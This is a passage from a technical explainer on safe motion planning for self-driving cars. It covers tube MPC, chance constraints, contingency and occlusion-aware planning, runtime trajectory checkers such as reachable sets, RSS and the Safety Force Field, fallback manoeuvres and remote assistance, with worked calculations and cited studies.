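The study also describes one way a planner can respond when no trajectory satisfies every limit. The solver reports one of four outcomes: a best plan, a valid but imperfect plan, proof that no valid plan exists, or failure to find one. The last two need different responses, because more computing time may help a solver that ran out of time but won't help when no valid plan exists. The four fixed steps give the solver up to 180 ms instead of the usual 30 ms.

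A backup planner runs alongside the main planner on a separate computer, with a different solver, a better tyre model and no comfort or traffic-rule limits. If the main planner cannot find a plan but the backup can, the car follows the backup's plan. If both fail, the car can follow the stored plan for a few steps before an independent emergency planner takes over. Conrad and Schildbach leave the design of that emergency planner, which handles the hardest case, to whoever integrates the system.

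They ran no simulations. Their list contains candidate triggering conditions, and they note that some may affect other parts of the vehicle instead. The backup planner receives the same inputs as the main one, so if perception misses an object, both will plan as if it were not there. The study assumes that the planner's inputs are complete and correct, apart from stated error bounds. The measures below deal with incomplete or incorrect inputs.

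### Tube MPC: room for the car to stray from its plan

A good plan fails if the car does not follow it closely enough. Conrad and Schildbach's planner may rely on the controller staying within 10 cm of the planned path at up to 30 km/h and within 20 cm at up to 130 km/h. Tube MPC is a way to derive such a limit and build it into the plan.

The planner first computes a nominal trajectory x̄ with commands ū, as if nothing disturbed the car. A feedback law then corrects any deviation as it arises:

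u = ū + K(x − x̄)

If the disturbances stay within a known bound, the car stays within a region around the nominal trajectory, called the tube. The planner tightens every limit by the size of the tube. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the guarantee that if the nominal trajectory respects the tightened limits, the real car respects the original ones, and every later planning cycle has a solution provided the first one did.

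Suppose the feedback removes a fifth of the sideways error at each step and wind adds at most 4 cm. The error can never exceed 4/0.2 = 20 cm. A car 1.93 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 78 cm free on each side, of which the nominal plan may use 58 cm. If a gust adds 6 cm per step instead, the error can grow to 30 cm and the guarantee no longer applies. As *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) explains, the method needs only upper bounds on the uncertainty. It can therefore be used when the probabilities are unknown, but the guarantee depends on those bounds being correct.

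The planner must also leave some steering and braking in reserve for the corrections. If they may take up to 1 m/s² of braking, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² can plan for only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, this raises its planned stopping distance from 10 m to 12.5 m. *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (2026) describes the same two restrictions on a racetrack, where the car keeps away from the track limits and holds some of its acceleration in reserve.

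A tube of fixed size must be large enough for the worst moment of the drive. The racetrack controller instead treats the tube's size as part of the predicted state, so the tube grows in aggressive manoeuvres and shrinks afterwards. For lane keeping, *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) adapts the tightening to the road's curvature, using values from a precomputed table. This is less conservative than always assuming the sharpest bend, but the curvature is estimated from a camera, and if the estimate is too low, the margin will be too small for the bend.

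Tubes work well for errors in the car's own motion, because feedback keeps those errors small, but they work poorly for errors in predicting other drivers. If another car may brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², after five seconds it could be up to 25 m ahead of or behind its predicted position. A planner that kept clear of that whole range would rarely be able to merge.

### Chance constraints: a limit on the probability of a collision

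A chance constraint accepts a small, stated risk. The planner requires that

P(gap < 0) ≤ ε

where the gap is the true distance to the other vehicle and ε is the permitted probability of violation. If the position error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this becomes an ordinary margin on the planned gap:

margin = σ · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − ε)

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a limit of 0.1%, that number is 3.09, which equals 0.93 m when σ = 0.3 m.

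That figure covers a single moment. To keep the total risk below 0.1% over ten time steps, the designer can give each step a limit of 0.01%, which requires a margin of 3.72 standard deviations, or 1.12 m. Adding up the risks is valid even when the errors at different steps are related, but the resulting limit is usually too strict, because an error in one step tends to persist into the next and the ten risks largely overlap. Dividing each step's limit among five road users raises the margin only to 1.23 m.

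An error in σ matters far more. If the true standard deviation is 0.45 m, the car violates the 0.93 m margin about 2% of the time, twenty times the limit. The planner cannot detect this, because every plan meets the limit according to its own calculation.

The normal distribution is also an assumption, and the size of the margin depends heavily on it. A designer who knew only that σ is 0.3 m, and not the shape of the distribution, would need a margin of 9.5 m for the same 0.1%. Perception produces rare, large errors when it confuses two objects or loses track of one, so a developer should check the tail of the error distribution against recorded data as well as its spread.

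On the narrow street, Li and colleagues' car left 0.4 m between itself and the parked vehicle. With σ = 0.3 m, the chance of contact at that clearance is 9%. A 0.93 m margin reduces this risk, but it moves the car's side from about half a metre over the centre line to more than a metre over it, which increases the car's exposure to oncoming traffic.

Predictions often have more than one peak. Suppose the car ahead is equally likely to keep its lane or to move one lane (3.5 m) to the left. A single normal distribution fitted to both possibilities is centred on the line between the lanes, where the car is unlikely to end up. Its standard deviation is 1.8 m, which calls for a margin of 5.5 m. A mixture of two narrow distributions needs less than a metre around each likely position. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) found that such mixtures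 gave less conservative trajectories than a single normal distribution and kept violations within the limit, in driving examples that were not closed-loop tests. An ordinary chance constraint counts a scraped mirror and a head-on crash as one violation each, so the same paper also offers a constraint on conditional value at risk, which limits the average size of violations in the worst cases.

### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

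Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, measured how a planner with chance constraints performs when it uses the wrong σ. They simulated a small wheeled robot crossing a 40 m corridor among pedestrians, with at least 100 runs per setting. The planner tried 400 variations of its commands in each cycle. A robot moving at 1 m/s is very different from a car on a road, but the risk calculation is the same.

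In the densest crowd, the planner with its default settings reached its goal in 78% of runs. A similar planner that ignored the uncertainty in the robot's own position reached it in 50% and was slightly slower.

The team then made the uncertainty estimates too small or too large on purpose. These are the results for the densest crowd:

| Uncertainty in pedestrians' motion | Uncertainty in robot's position | Runs reaching the goal | Average speed | Predicted risk | Time steps too close to a person |
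|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 88% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Too small | Too large | 47% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Too large | Too small | 95% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Too large | Too large | 67% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

When the planner assumed both uncertainties were small, the robot came too close to people about fifty times as often as the planner predicted. Even at its most cautious setting, the planner predicted less than half of the times this happened. A limit on predicted risk is therefore little evidence of safety until someone has compared the predictions with outcomes.

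In the last row, exaggerating both uncertainties unexpectedly made the robot faster and less successful than exaggerating only one did. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. Suppose a pedestrian's predicted position is exactly where the robot is heading, and a collision means coming within 0.8 m. If σ is 0.3 m in each direction, the calculated risk is 97%. If σ is 3 m, the pedestrian could be almost anywhere nearby, so the calculated risk falls to 3.5%, and a planner with a 5% limit would drive straight at the predicted position.

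This is consistent with the margin formula, in which a larger σ always means a wider gap. The formula is based on the probability that the other vehicle is on the wrong side of a line, whereas dilution arises when the planner calculates the probability that the vehicle is inside a small area. A reviewer should find out which calculation the planner uses before accepting inflated uncertainty as a safety measure. In the table, the robot that underestimated both uncertainties did better than the one that overestimated both, so overconfidence is not always the worst error.

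Designers can avoid guessing σ by setting the margin from recorded errors. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) records the largest deviation between the model's trajectory and the true one for each of a set of planning problems. In the standard form of this method, called conformal prediction, the designer sorts the deviations and takes one near the top of the list as the margin. The errors don't have to be normally distributed. However, a 0.1% limit requires at least 999 recorded problems, and the guarantee covers only new problems from the same distribution, so calibration on dry roads gives no guarantee on wet ones.

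### Contingency planning: one beginning, several continuations

Some uncertainty is about which of a few things will happen. An oncoming driver will either give way or not, and a margin wide enough for both outcomes is usually just a decision to stop. Contingency planning prepares a separate continuation for each outcome and requires all of them to start with the same commands. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, write the problem in roughly this form:

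minimise Σ<sub>b</sub> w<sub>b</sub> J<sub>b</sub>, with every branch b safe, and u<sub>k</sub><sup>b</sup> = u<sub>k</sub><sup>b′</sup> for all k before the branching time

J<sub>b</sub> is the cost of branch b, and w<sub>b</sub> is its weight, typically its probability. The last condition keeps the planner from acting on information it does not have yet. The weights affect only the cost, so an unlikely branch still has to be safe.

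On the narrow street, the car can hold its 10 m/s for about two seconds and still stop short of the parked vehicle (ignoring response time). If the oncoming driver's intention becomes clear within those two seconds, the planner can wait without slowing the car, then follow either the branch that passes or the branch that brakes. If it takes 2.5 seconds to become clear, the shared part of the plan has to slow the car gently to about 8.7 m/s, a small delay that keeps both options open. The car would already be stopping if the planner had assumed the worst throughout, and it would be unable to stop in time if the planner had assumed the best and been wrong.

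The older approach, min-max MPC, optimises against the worst case. Its simplest form seeks a single sequence of commands that works for every possible disturbance. Zheng and colleagues call the result overly conservative because it ignores the planner's ability to react later. Contingency planning takes that ability into account for a short list of outcomes.

If the designer sets the branching time too late, the car drives as if it will learn nothing for several seconds, but if it is too early, the plan relies on information that has not arrived. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) points out that a single branching time also assumes that everything becomes clear at once. With two oncoming cars, one driver may reveal their intention after one second and the other after three, so the paper proposes a series of branching times, with some of the possibilities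 ruled out at each.

The number of branches grows quickly with the number of road users. Five road users with three options each produce 243 combinations, and a planner with a 100 ms cycle cannot optimise them all in detail. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a learned generative model to sample a few short opening segments and several long continuations of each, then picks a plan that performs well across the sampled continuations. Sampling takes little computation, but it may miss a rare manoeuvre.

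More generally, the method's guarantee does not hold if a driver does something that is not in the tree. Pruning branches creates the same problem. In an illustrative rule from Zheng and colleagues, the planner treats an intention as settled once its probability exceeds 95%. At exactly that threshold, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would be wrong one time in twenty, so the planner should keep a way to stop after it has dropped the other branch. Each branch must also end in a state from which the car can stay safe, because a branch that avoids a collision for five seconds may lead to an unavoidable one in the sixth. Conrad and Schildbach's planner uses X<sup>final</sup> in much the same way.

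### Planning for road users hidden from view

A car hidden by a bus or a hill does not appear in the planner's inputs. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions between October 2023 and April 2024, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, in which a larger vehicle blocked a driverless Waymo's view of another road user. The reports do not assign blame or show what the planner assumed about the hidden area, so they establish only that such collisions happen.

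To be safe, the car must be able to stop within the road it can see. If r is the visible distance, t the response time and a the braking, the speed v has to satisfy

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ r

Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill with a target speed of 15 m/s, as the visible distance fell from 50 m to 15 m. With a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car can stop within 15 m only if it reaches the crest at 11.3 m/s or less. At 15 m/s it needs 25.5 m to stop, and would hit a stationary car that appeared 15 m ahead at about 10 m/s (37 km/h).

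They compared three versions of the same planner:

| Version | Stationary car behind the crest | Empty road behind the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only what it can see | Cannot stop in time | Drives smoothly near its target speed |
| Same planner with a safety filter that allows for hidden cars | Brakes hard and stops just in time | Brakes just as hard, then speeds up until the filter intervenes again |
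| Plans for hidden cars from the start | Slows early and stops in time | Slows early, with no emergency braking |

The third version builds a tree of possible speed profiles and keeps only those that pass two tests. The profile must avoid collisions if visible traffic behaves as predicted and nothing hidden emerges (the "hope"), and braking fully from the end of the profile must avoid everything that could be hidden there (the "prepare"). The planner optimises its cost function for the first case alone. It predicts how much road it will be able to see at each point, so it slows the car before the view shortens, whereas the filter in the second version intervenes only when the car is about to lose its last chance to stop. Both prevent the collision, so a collision count alone would not distinguish them.

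This is one simulated scenario with one lane and no steering. The planner knew the shape of the hill, perception was perfect wherever the car had a clear view, and hidden vehicles were moving forwards or standing still. A wrong-way driver coming over the crest would break the guarantee.

Hidden pedestrians are a harder case. If the car passes the parked vehicle on the narrow street with 0.4 m to spare, someone stepping out from behind it at 1.5 m/s reaches the car's path in under 0.3 seconds. If they step out right in front of the bumper, the car will hit them at any useful speed, so ruling out every such collision would mean never passing a parked vehicle. The developer has to make assumptions about hidden people, such as how fast they move or how close to a moving car they will step out, and justify them in the same way as the RSS parameters. Nyberg and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers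 only hidden road users who obey the rules.

### When caution leaves no way forward

Suppose a second vehicle parks opposite the first and also takes up 1.7 m of its lane. The remaining gap is 3.6 m, which leaves a 1.93 m wide car about 0.83 m on each side. A human driver would slow down and go through. A planner that needs 0.93 m on each side requires a gap of 3.79 m, so it finds no feasible trajectory and stops, and the car stays there because neither parked vehicle is going to move.

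Researchers call this the frozen robot problem. Zheng and colleagues trace it to worst-case methods, which can rule out every action in dense traffic. Serfling and colleagues measured a milder form in a medium-density crowd. Their planner took an average of 63 seconds to reach its goal when it overestimated the uncertainty in pedestrians' motion, compared with 46 seconds when it underestimated that uncertainty. It reached the goal in about 99% of runs in both cases. Overestimating the uncertainty reduced the share of time the planner spent too close to people from 3.1% to 2.5%.

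Unnecessary braking can also hurt people. Conrad and Schildbach list a vehicle following closely behind as a triggering condition because a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision, even though the following driver is responsible for keeping a safe distance.

Passengers and other drivers notice both problems. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, reports that some robotaxi riders have experienced sudden stops, and Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman stuck for 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection. Neither article establishes a cause, which could be an overcautious planner, a perception error or a lost connection.

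If the risk limit keeps the car from passing between the parked vehicles, improving the measurement is usually better than loosening the limit. If σ falls from 0.3 m to 0.25 m, the margin at 0.1% shrinks to 0.77 m and the car fits. Sensors often measure more accurately at close range, so the planner may find that the gap is wide enough if it creeps forward and updates σ as it approaches, rather than stopping 20 m short and keeping its first estimate.

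The total margin can also become larger than necessary when several teams each add their own. If perception, prediction and control each contribute an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, three separate margins of 0.93 m add up to 2.8 m. The combined error has a standard deviation of 0.52 m, so a single margin of 1.6 m would cover it. This reduction depends on the errors being independent, which they aren't if, for example, a bad speed estimate affects both perception and prediction.

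There will still be times when no trajectory meets every limit, so the designer has to decide in advance which limits the planner may relax. Conrad and Schildbach sensibly let it relax comfort limits and traffic rules but not collision avoidance, with one exception. When a faster car cuts in, it immediately violates the minimum following distance but is already pulling away, so their planner briefly relaxes that distance instead of braking.

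A developer should log every cycle in which the planner found no valid plan, along with the solver's outcome and what blocked a plan. If the solver repeatedly proves that no plan exists in gaps that human drivers use every day, the margins or the error estimates behind them are too large. If it repeatedly runs out of time in the same places, the problem is the computation, and narrower margins would reduce protection without getting the car moving.

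## Checking trajectories at run time and falling back safely

Margins, chance constraints and contingency branches are all part of the planner, so a mistake in the planner can make them ineffective. A runtime checker is a separate component that accepts or rejects each planned trajectory before the vehicle follows it. Judging a trajectory is easier than finding a good one, so the checker can be much smaller than the planner, and a separate team can build and verify it.

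### Why a checker can lower the demands on the planner

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a common arrangement, the simplex architecture. An advanced controller normally drives the vehicle while a simple baseline controller stands by. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when a safety condition fails, and switches back only when the condition holds by some margin. Without this margin, the vehicle could switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers.

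ISO 26262 ranks safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D (the most demanding). Developers struggle to show that a learned planner meets level D because they cannot trace how it reaches its decisions. The standard allows ASIL decomposition, in which independent components share a requirement. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher et al., 2025) describes how a level D checker can supervise an uncertified planner on this basis. Developers could then retrain the planner without certifying each new version.

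This decomposition works only if the checker and the planner are unlikely to fail together, so the checker needs at least its own processor. Whatever drives the vehicle after a rejection must also be as dependable as the checker. Decomposition deals with faults, but a checker can also have functional insufficiencies. Even a level D checker that runs without faults can misjudge a trajectory if its rule is inadequate.

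*Mosaic* (2026) replaces the built-in safety checks of two planners with a single shared checker, which rejects any trajectory that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. If one planner's trajectory fails the check, the system tries the other's before resorting to emergency braking. Each rejection can be traced to a planner and a reason.

A trajectory that passes the check may still lead to an unavoidable crash, as with the branches of a contingency plan, because two seconds is a short warning. A car can stop for a stationary obstacle two seconds ahead only if its speed is at most four times its braking rate. The planners' original checks operated only below 5 m/s and used braking of 4.05 m/s², which is enough up to 16 m/s. *Mosaic* applies the check at every speed and brakes harder, but a car at 20 m/s would need at least 5 m/s² even if it responded instantly.

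### Fail-safe planning with reachable sets

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) requires every accepted trajectory to lead to a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely. The method uses reachable sets, which contain every state a vehicle could get to by a given time. Althoff and Dolan (2014) had already checked trajectories this way in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, as described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, and Pek added a fallback that is always ready.

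In each planning cycle, the checker goes through five steps:

1. It computes everywhere that each road user could legally be at each moment. It starts from the measured positions and speeds, with their error bounds. Other drivers may brake or accelerate up to a set limit, but the checker assumes that they do not reverse, enter lanes meant for the opposite direction, or cut in too closely.
2. It finds the states in which the car could stay safe indefinitely, because it has room either to brake behind the vehicle ahead or to swerve into a free lane. Pek calls these states invariably safe.
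3. It follows the planner's trajectory to the last moment at which the car is still in such a state.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids every place found in step 1. This trajectory ends with the car stationary in a permitted area or following another vehicle at a safe distance.
5. If it finds one in time, the car may drive the planner's trajectory up to the branching point, and the checker stores the fail-safe trajectory. If it does not, the car drives the fail-safe trajectory stored in the previous cycle.

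The condition on the combined trajectory is

occ(x(t)) ∩ O(t) = ∅ for every t up to t<sub>end</sub>, and x(t<sub>end</sub>) ∈ S(t<sub>end</sub>)

where occ(x(t)) is the ground the car covers at time t, O(t) is all the ground that others could legally cover, and S(t) is the set of invariably safe states.

Suppose the oncoming car on the narrow street is 110 m away and both cars are travelling at 10 m/s. The automated car needs 50 m, or five seconds, to pass the parked vehicle and return to its lane. If the oncoming driver holds 10 m/s, a gap of 100 m is enough, so the planner decides to pass. But the driver could legally accelerate, say at 2 m/s² up to a limit of 50 km/h, and would cover 66 m in five seconds. The pass would then need a gap of 116 m, so the checker cannot verify it.

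The checker can still verify the next stretch of road, because the car has room to brake behind the parked vehicle. If the oncoming driver is still travelling at 10 m/s after 1.5 seconds, the gap is 80 m and the rest of the pass takes 3.5 seconds. Finishing it needs just under 80 m in the worst case, so the checker accepts the pass half a second before the car would have had to brake.

Da (2022) argues in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* that avoiding the whole reachable set ignores the car's ability to react later, the same objection that Zheng and colleagues raised to min-max MPC. Pek's method uses this ability by checking again in each cycle, but it fixes each fail-safe trajectory in advance. Da instead proposes verifying a strategy whose fallback depends on what the car observes. In simulated left turns and merges, this approach let the car negotiate for space more effectively.

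### What the method guarantees

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines legal safety as a guarantee that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The proof is by induction. The car starts in a safe state, such as being parked. In each later cycle, it follows either a newly verified trajectory or the previous fail-safe one, which remains valid because it already allowed for every legal movement by other road users.

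The proof depends on several assumptions, and Pek's own tests put most of them under strain:

| Assumption | What the thesis reports |
|---|---|
| Measurements stay within their error bounds | The bounds came from the standard deviations in the tracking software |
| Other road users obey the encoded rules | In a jaywalking scenario, the rule against crossing had to be lifted beforehand |
| The car follows the fail-safe trajectory | It strayed by up to 2.25 m |
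| Software and hardware carry out the mathematics correctly | The prototype's code was not formally verified |

If the error bounds extend one standard deviation each way and the errors are normally distributed, the true value lies outside the bounds almost a third of the time. A deviation of 2.25 m is over five times the 0.4 m clearance on the narrow street. Pek proposes covering such deviations with precomputed manoeuvres whose worst-case errors are known. In a preliminary test with 16,000 of these manoeuvres, some of the car's possible positions during an evasive manoeuvre were beyond the road boundary.

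### Tests on a track, in simulation and on recorded traffic

Pek ran 127 tests in a BMW 7 Series on a closed track, at up to 15 m/s, with foam dummies and simulated vehicles as obstacles. In some tests, Pek had the planner produce random trajectories regardless of what was in front of the car. In one of these, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just short. In another, the car swerved into the next lane at 13 m/s. The tests show that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, but the track had no other traffic.

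In a simulation of dense motorway traffic, a planner trained by reinforcement learning drove ten scenarios without a collision while the checker was on, but crashed in nine of them when the checker was switched off. The checker had removed dangerous options during training, so the planner never had to learn to avoid collisions itself. Training with a checker can therefore make a planner more dependent on it.

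The most informative test used recordings of a person driving a 17 km commuter route near Munich. Pek treated the driver's current control input, held for six seconds, as the planned trajectory. On the drive with the most rejections out of four, the checker verified 6,056 of 6,157 trajectories (98.4%). Pek examined the other 101 individually:

| Reason for rejection | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
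| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High measurement uncertainty | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian stepped into the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| The optimisation software failed | 14 | No |
| A vehicle drove off the mapped area | 7 | No |

Over 21 minutes, a rejection rate of 1.6% amounts to one rejection every 12 seconds on average, and one false alarm every 23 seconds. Some of these came in clusters. The thesis reports no missed dangers because it counts any situation that meets the legal specification as safe. The car never acted on the rejections, so the test cannot show how traffic would have responded.

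Each check took an average of 20.1 ms to compute the prediction and 16.1 ms to compute the fail-safe trajectory, well within the roughly 210 ms between checks. A safety argument would also need the worst-case computation times.

### Trajectories that arrive late

Moller and colleagues add a timer to the checker because a safe trajectory is of little use if it arrives too late. The checker reports a fault if too much time passes since the last valid trajectory, whether the planner has crashed, the computer is overloaded or the hardware has failed. The timer should restart only for valid trajectories, because a planner that sends only unusable ones, even every 50 ms, should count as unresponsive.

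The team ran the checker on an automotive processor with a real-time operating system and compared it with a much faster desktop computer:

| Time per trajectory | Automotive processor | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.10 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Longest | 1.20 ms | 1.53 ms |

The desktop was six times faster than the automotive processor on average, but its slowest time was longer, and a component must meet its deadline even in the worst case. Three further runs of 10,000 trajectories on the automotive processor gave similarly steady times. Message times between the computers were less predictable, and the timer cannot distinguish a delayed message from a delayed plan.

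This is an early prototype. It checked recorded trajectories, and when the team inserted gaps between them, it logged the delays but had no fallback to activate. It does not check for collisions yet, so its 1.1 ms is not comparable with Pek's 36 ms. The hard limits cover acceleration along the path, curvature and turning rate, while sideways acceleration only adds to a penalty score. A trajectory that takes a bend of 20 m radius at 20 m/s could therefore pass, although it requires 20 m/s² of sideways acceleration, about twice what a dry road allows.

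### RSS and the Safety Force Field as checkers

RSS, whose distance formula is explained above, fits the simplex architecture well. The decision module compares the current gap with the minimum safe distance, and the baseline controller carries out the proper response. This takes much less computation than finding reachable sets, but *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proof places constraints on every road user involved, not only the automated car.

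NVIDIA's Safety Force Field (SFF) has a similar aim. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) accept that a vehicle cannot guarantee safety regardless of what others do, but hold that it can guarantee not to contribute to an unsafe situation. SFF assigns each road user a safety procedure, such as braking in a straight line. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Workflow* defines a road user's claimed set as the space and time it would take up during that procedure. According to NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field*, the software predicts whether the vehicle would collide with another road user if all of them carried out their safety procedures, and turns each predicted collision into limits on the vehicle's controls.

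| | RSS | SFF | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about others | They brake and respond within set limits | They carry out their safety procedures | They may do anything legal |
| What the checker tests | Current distances against a formula | Whether claimed sets overlap | The trajectory and its fallback |
| When the test fails | The car makes the proper response | The checker limits the car's controls | The car drives the stored fallback |

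SFF and RSS can require similar gaps. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front one brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear one brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second. If SFF's safety procedures use those values, the claimed sets stay apart at a gap of 35 m. RSS requires 40 m because its formula also includes possible acceleration by the rear car before it responds. Mobileye's *Innovation requires originality* says that reading about SFF felt like looking in a mirror, though Mobileye developed RSS and competes with NVIDIA. NVIDIA says that SFF can also handle car parks and missing lane markings, where it is unclear which direction counts as sideways.

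The assumption about other drivers makes a bigger difference. On the narrow street, RSS accepted a gap of about 43 m because it assumes the oncoming driver will brake. The reachable-set check required almost 80 m to finish the pass because it assumes that driver may keep accelerating. Both designs come with a proof, so a reviewer should ask which assumption the checker uses.

### Does a checker make any planner safe?

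A checker that shares the main planner's inputs gives no protection against an object that perception has missed, and neither does Conrad and Schildbach's backup planner. Moller and colleagues' checker has its own processor but takes its list of objects and predictions from the main driving software. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a valet-parking system whose emergency brake acts when the object detector reports an obstacle nearby. The paper proposes using conditions such as fog and lighting to estimate how far to trust the detector. This estimate can warn of a bad situation but cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector has missed, whereas a second detection path with a different type of sensor could.

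A fallback that relies on other road users obeying the law may be unsafe when they break it. In the narrow-street example, an oncoming driver who ignored the speed limit and kept accelerating would cover 47 m in the last 3.5 seconds, and the cars would meet. Pek's checker stops assuming that a road user will follow a rule once it detects that user breaking it, but by then the stored fallback may no longer be safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway has no action that guarantees safety if the others may do anything, so a checker that required such a guarantee would prevent the car from driving at all. Developers have to decide which violations are common enough to plan for, and planning for more of them means more false alarms.

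False alarms matter because the car may brake for no visible reason. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s² from 13.6 m/s, with another car 10 m behind whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits it with a speed difference of 9 m/s (32 km/h). The automated car still counts as legally safe because the following driver was too close. The longest fallback in Pek's commuter recordings was a false alarm triggered by a vehicle that had left the map. The braking was gentler, slowing the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds (about 2.7 m/s²), which would leave that driver room to react.

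Fail-safe trajectories tend to brake hard because they start at the last possible moment. A developer can start them earlier and brake more gently, but this causes more interruptions. Fixing the causes of false alarms avoids this trade-off. In Pek's test, accounting for right-of-way rules alone would have removed 33 of the 54 false alarms.

A checker also enforces only the rules its developers gave it. SFF keeps obstacle avoidance separate from the rules of the road. NVIDIA presents this as an advantage, but it means that SFF alone could let a car run a red light at an empty junction. Pek's prototype can represent a red light as a stationary obstacle, so the collision check covers it. A missing rule for the car itself makes a checker too permissive, whereas a missing rule for other drivers makes it too cautious, because it then accounts for manoeuvres they won't make.

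### Choosing a minimal risk manoeuvre

A fail-safe trajectory prevents the next collision, but it may leave the car in a bad place. The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the options depend on what still works:

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, steering and a stored trajectory | Traffic from behind |
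| Pull over to the shoulder or kerb | Perception to the side and rear as well | A collision on the way there |
| Drive slowly to a safer place | Most of the system | A second failure before arrival |

If the car has lost all perception, it may only be able to stop in its lane, because it cannot detect whether the shoulder is free. If only the main planner has failed, pulling over is usually better on a fast road. Moller and colleagues plan to add a simplified planner that can generate such manoeuvres from limited information.

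Speed also limits the choice of fallback. Pek's fail-safe trajectories last five seconds, and at 100 km/h a car must brake at 5.6 m/s² or more to stop in that time. Braking at 3 m/s² takes over nine seconds and 129 m, so the car would have to store a longer trajectory. Other vehicles' reachable sets would also grow over that time and block more of the road.

Developers should list the places where the car must not stop. Pek's checker keeps the car from stopping inside an intersection, and the same rule would suit level crossings and fire station exits. A live motorway lane is harder to classify. Under the proof, a stationary car there counts as safe because drivers behind it must keep their distance, but the danger grows the longer it stays. A shoulder can help if the car is allowed to use it, and Pek asks legislators to permit this in emergencies. In one track test, the car swerved onto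 the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked.

After a collision, a self-driving car should normally stay where it is, because someone may be underneath. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her. Moving out of traffic is often the right response to a fault, but here it added to her injuries.

### What remote assistance can do

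A remote assistant advises the vehicle, for example by confirming that a lorry ahead has broken down and suggesting a way around it, while the planner continues to drive. A remote driver steers and brakes over the network. The possible backups in *A Safe Control Architecture Based on a Model Predictive Control Supervisor* include warning a human supervisor, switching to degraded control and moving to a safe state.

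Warning a remote assistant is too slow to prevent an imminent collision. Moller and colleagues cite human reaction times of 0.7 to 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 19 to 42 m. The assistant also needs time to understand a scene they were not watching, and network delay adds to the total. The connection may also fail at the same time as the car. The vehicle therefore has to reach a minimal risk condition without help, and the assistant's main task is to get it moving again afterwards.

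The checker should stay on while a remote assistant is helping the car. The assistant can reasonably let the car cross a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, but may not notice a cyclist on a delayed video feed. False alarms are harder to handle. If the checker treats a plastic bag as an obstacle, someone has to be able to overrule it or the car will stay stuck. Limiting the car to walking pace during an override keeps its stopping distance to about half a metre, which leaves some protection if the assistant is wrong about the bag.

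## Choosing where to use a learned planner

A runtime checker can supervise either a learned or a rule-based planner, but how often it has to intervene depends on the planner. How a developer trains a model largely determines the mistakes it will make. The developer also has to decide how much of the driving task to give the model, from forecasting the motion of one oncoming car to handling every step from camera input to trajectory.

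### Imitation learning: small errors that grow

Imitation learning trains a planner on recorded scenes, each paired with what the human driver did next, until the planner's output is close to the driver's. Most recordings show situations that arise when competent people drive. If the planner lets the car drift 30 cm towards the kerb, few recordings show a similar scene, so its next output is likely to be worse and the drift grows.

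Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on this effect. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert meets, the planner disagrees with the expert with probability ε. If J is the expected total cost, π the planner and π* the expert, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

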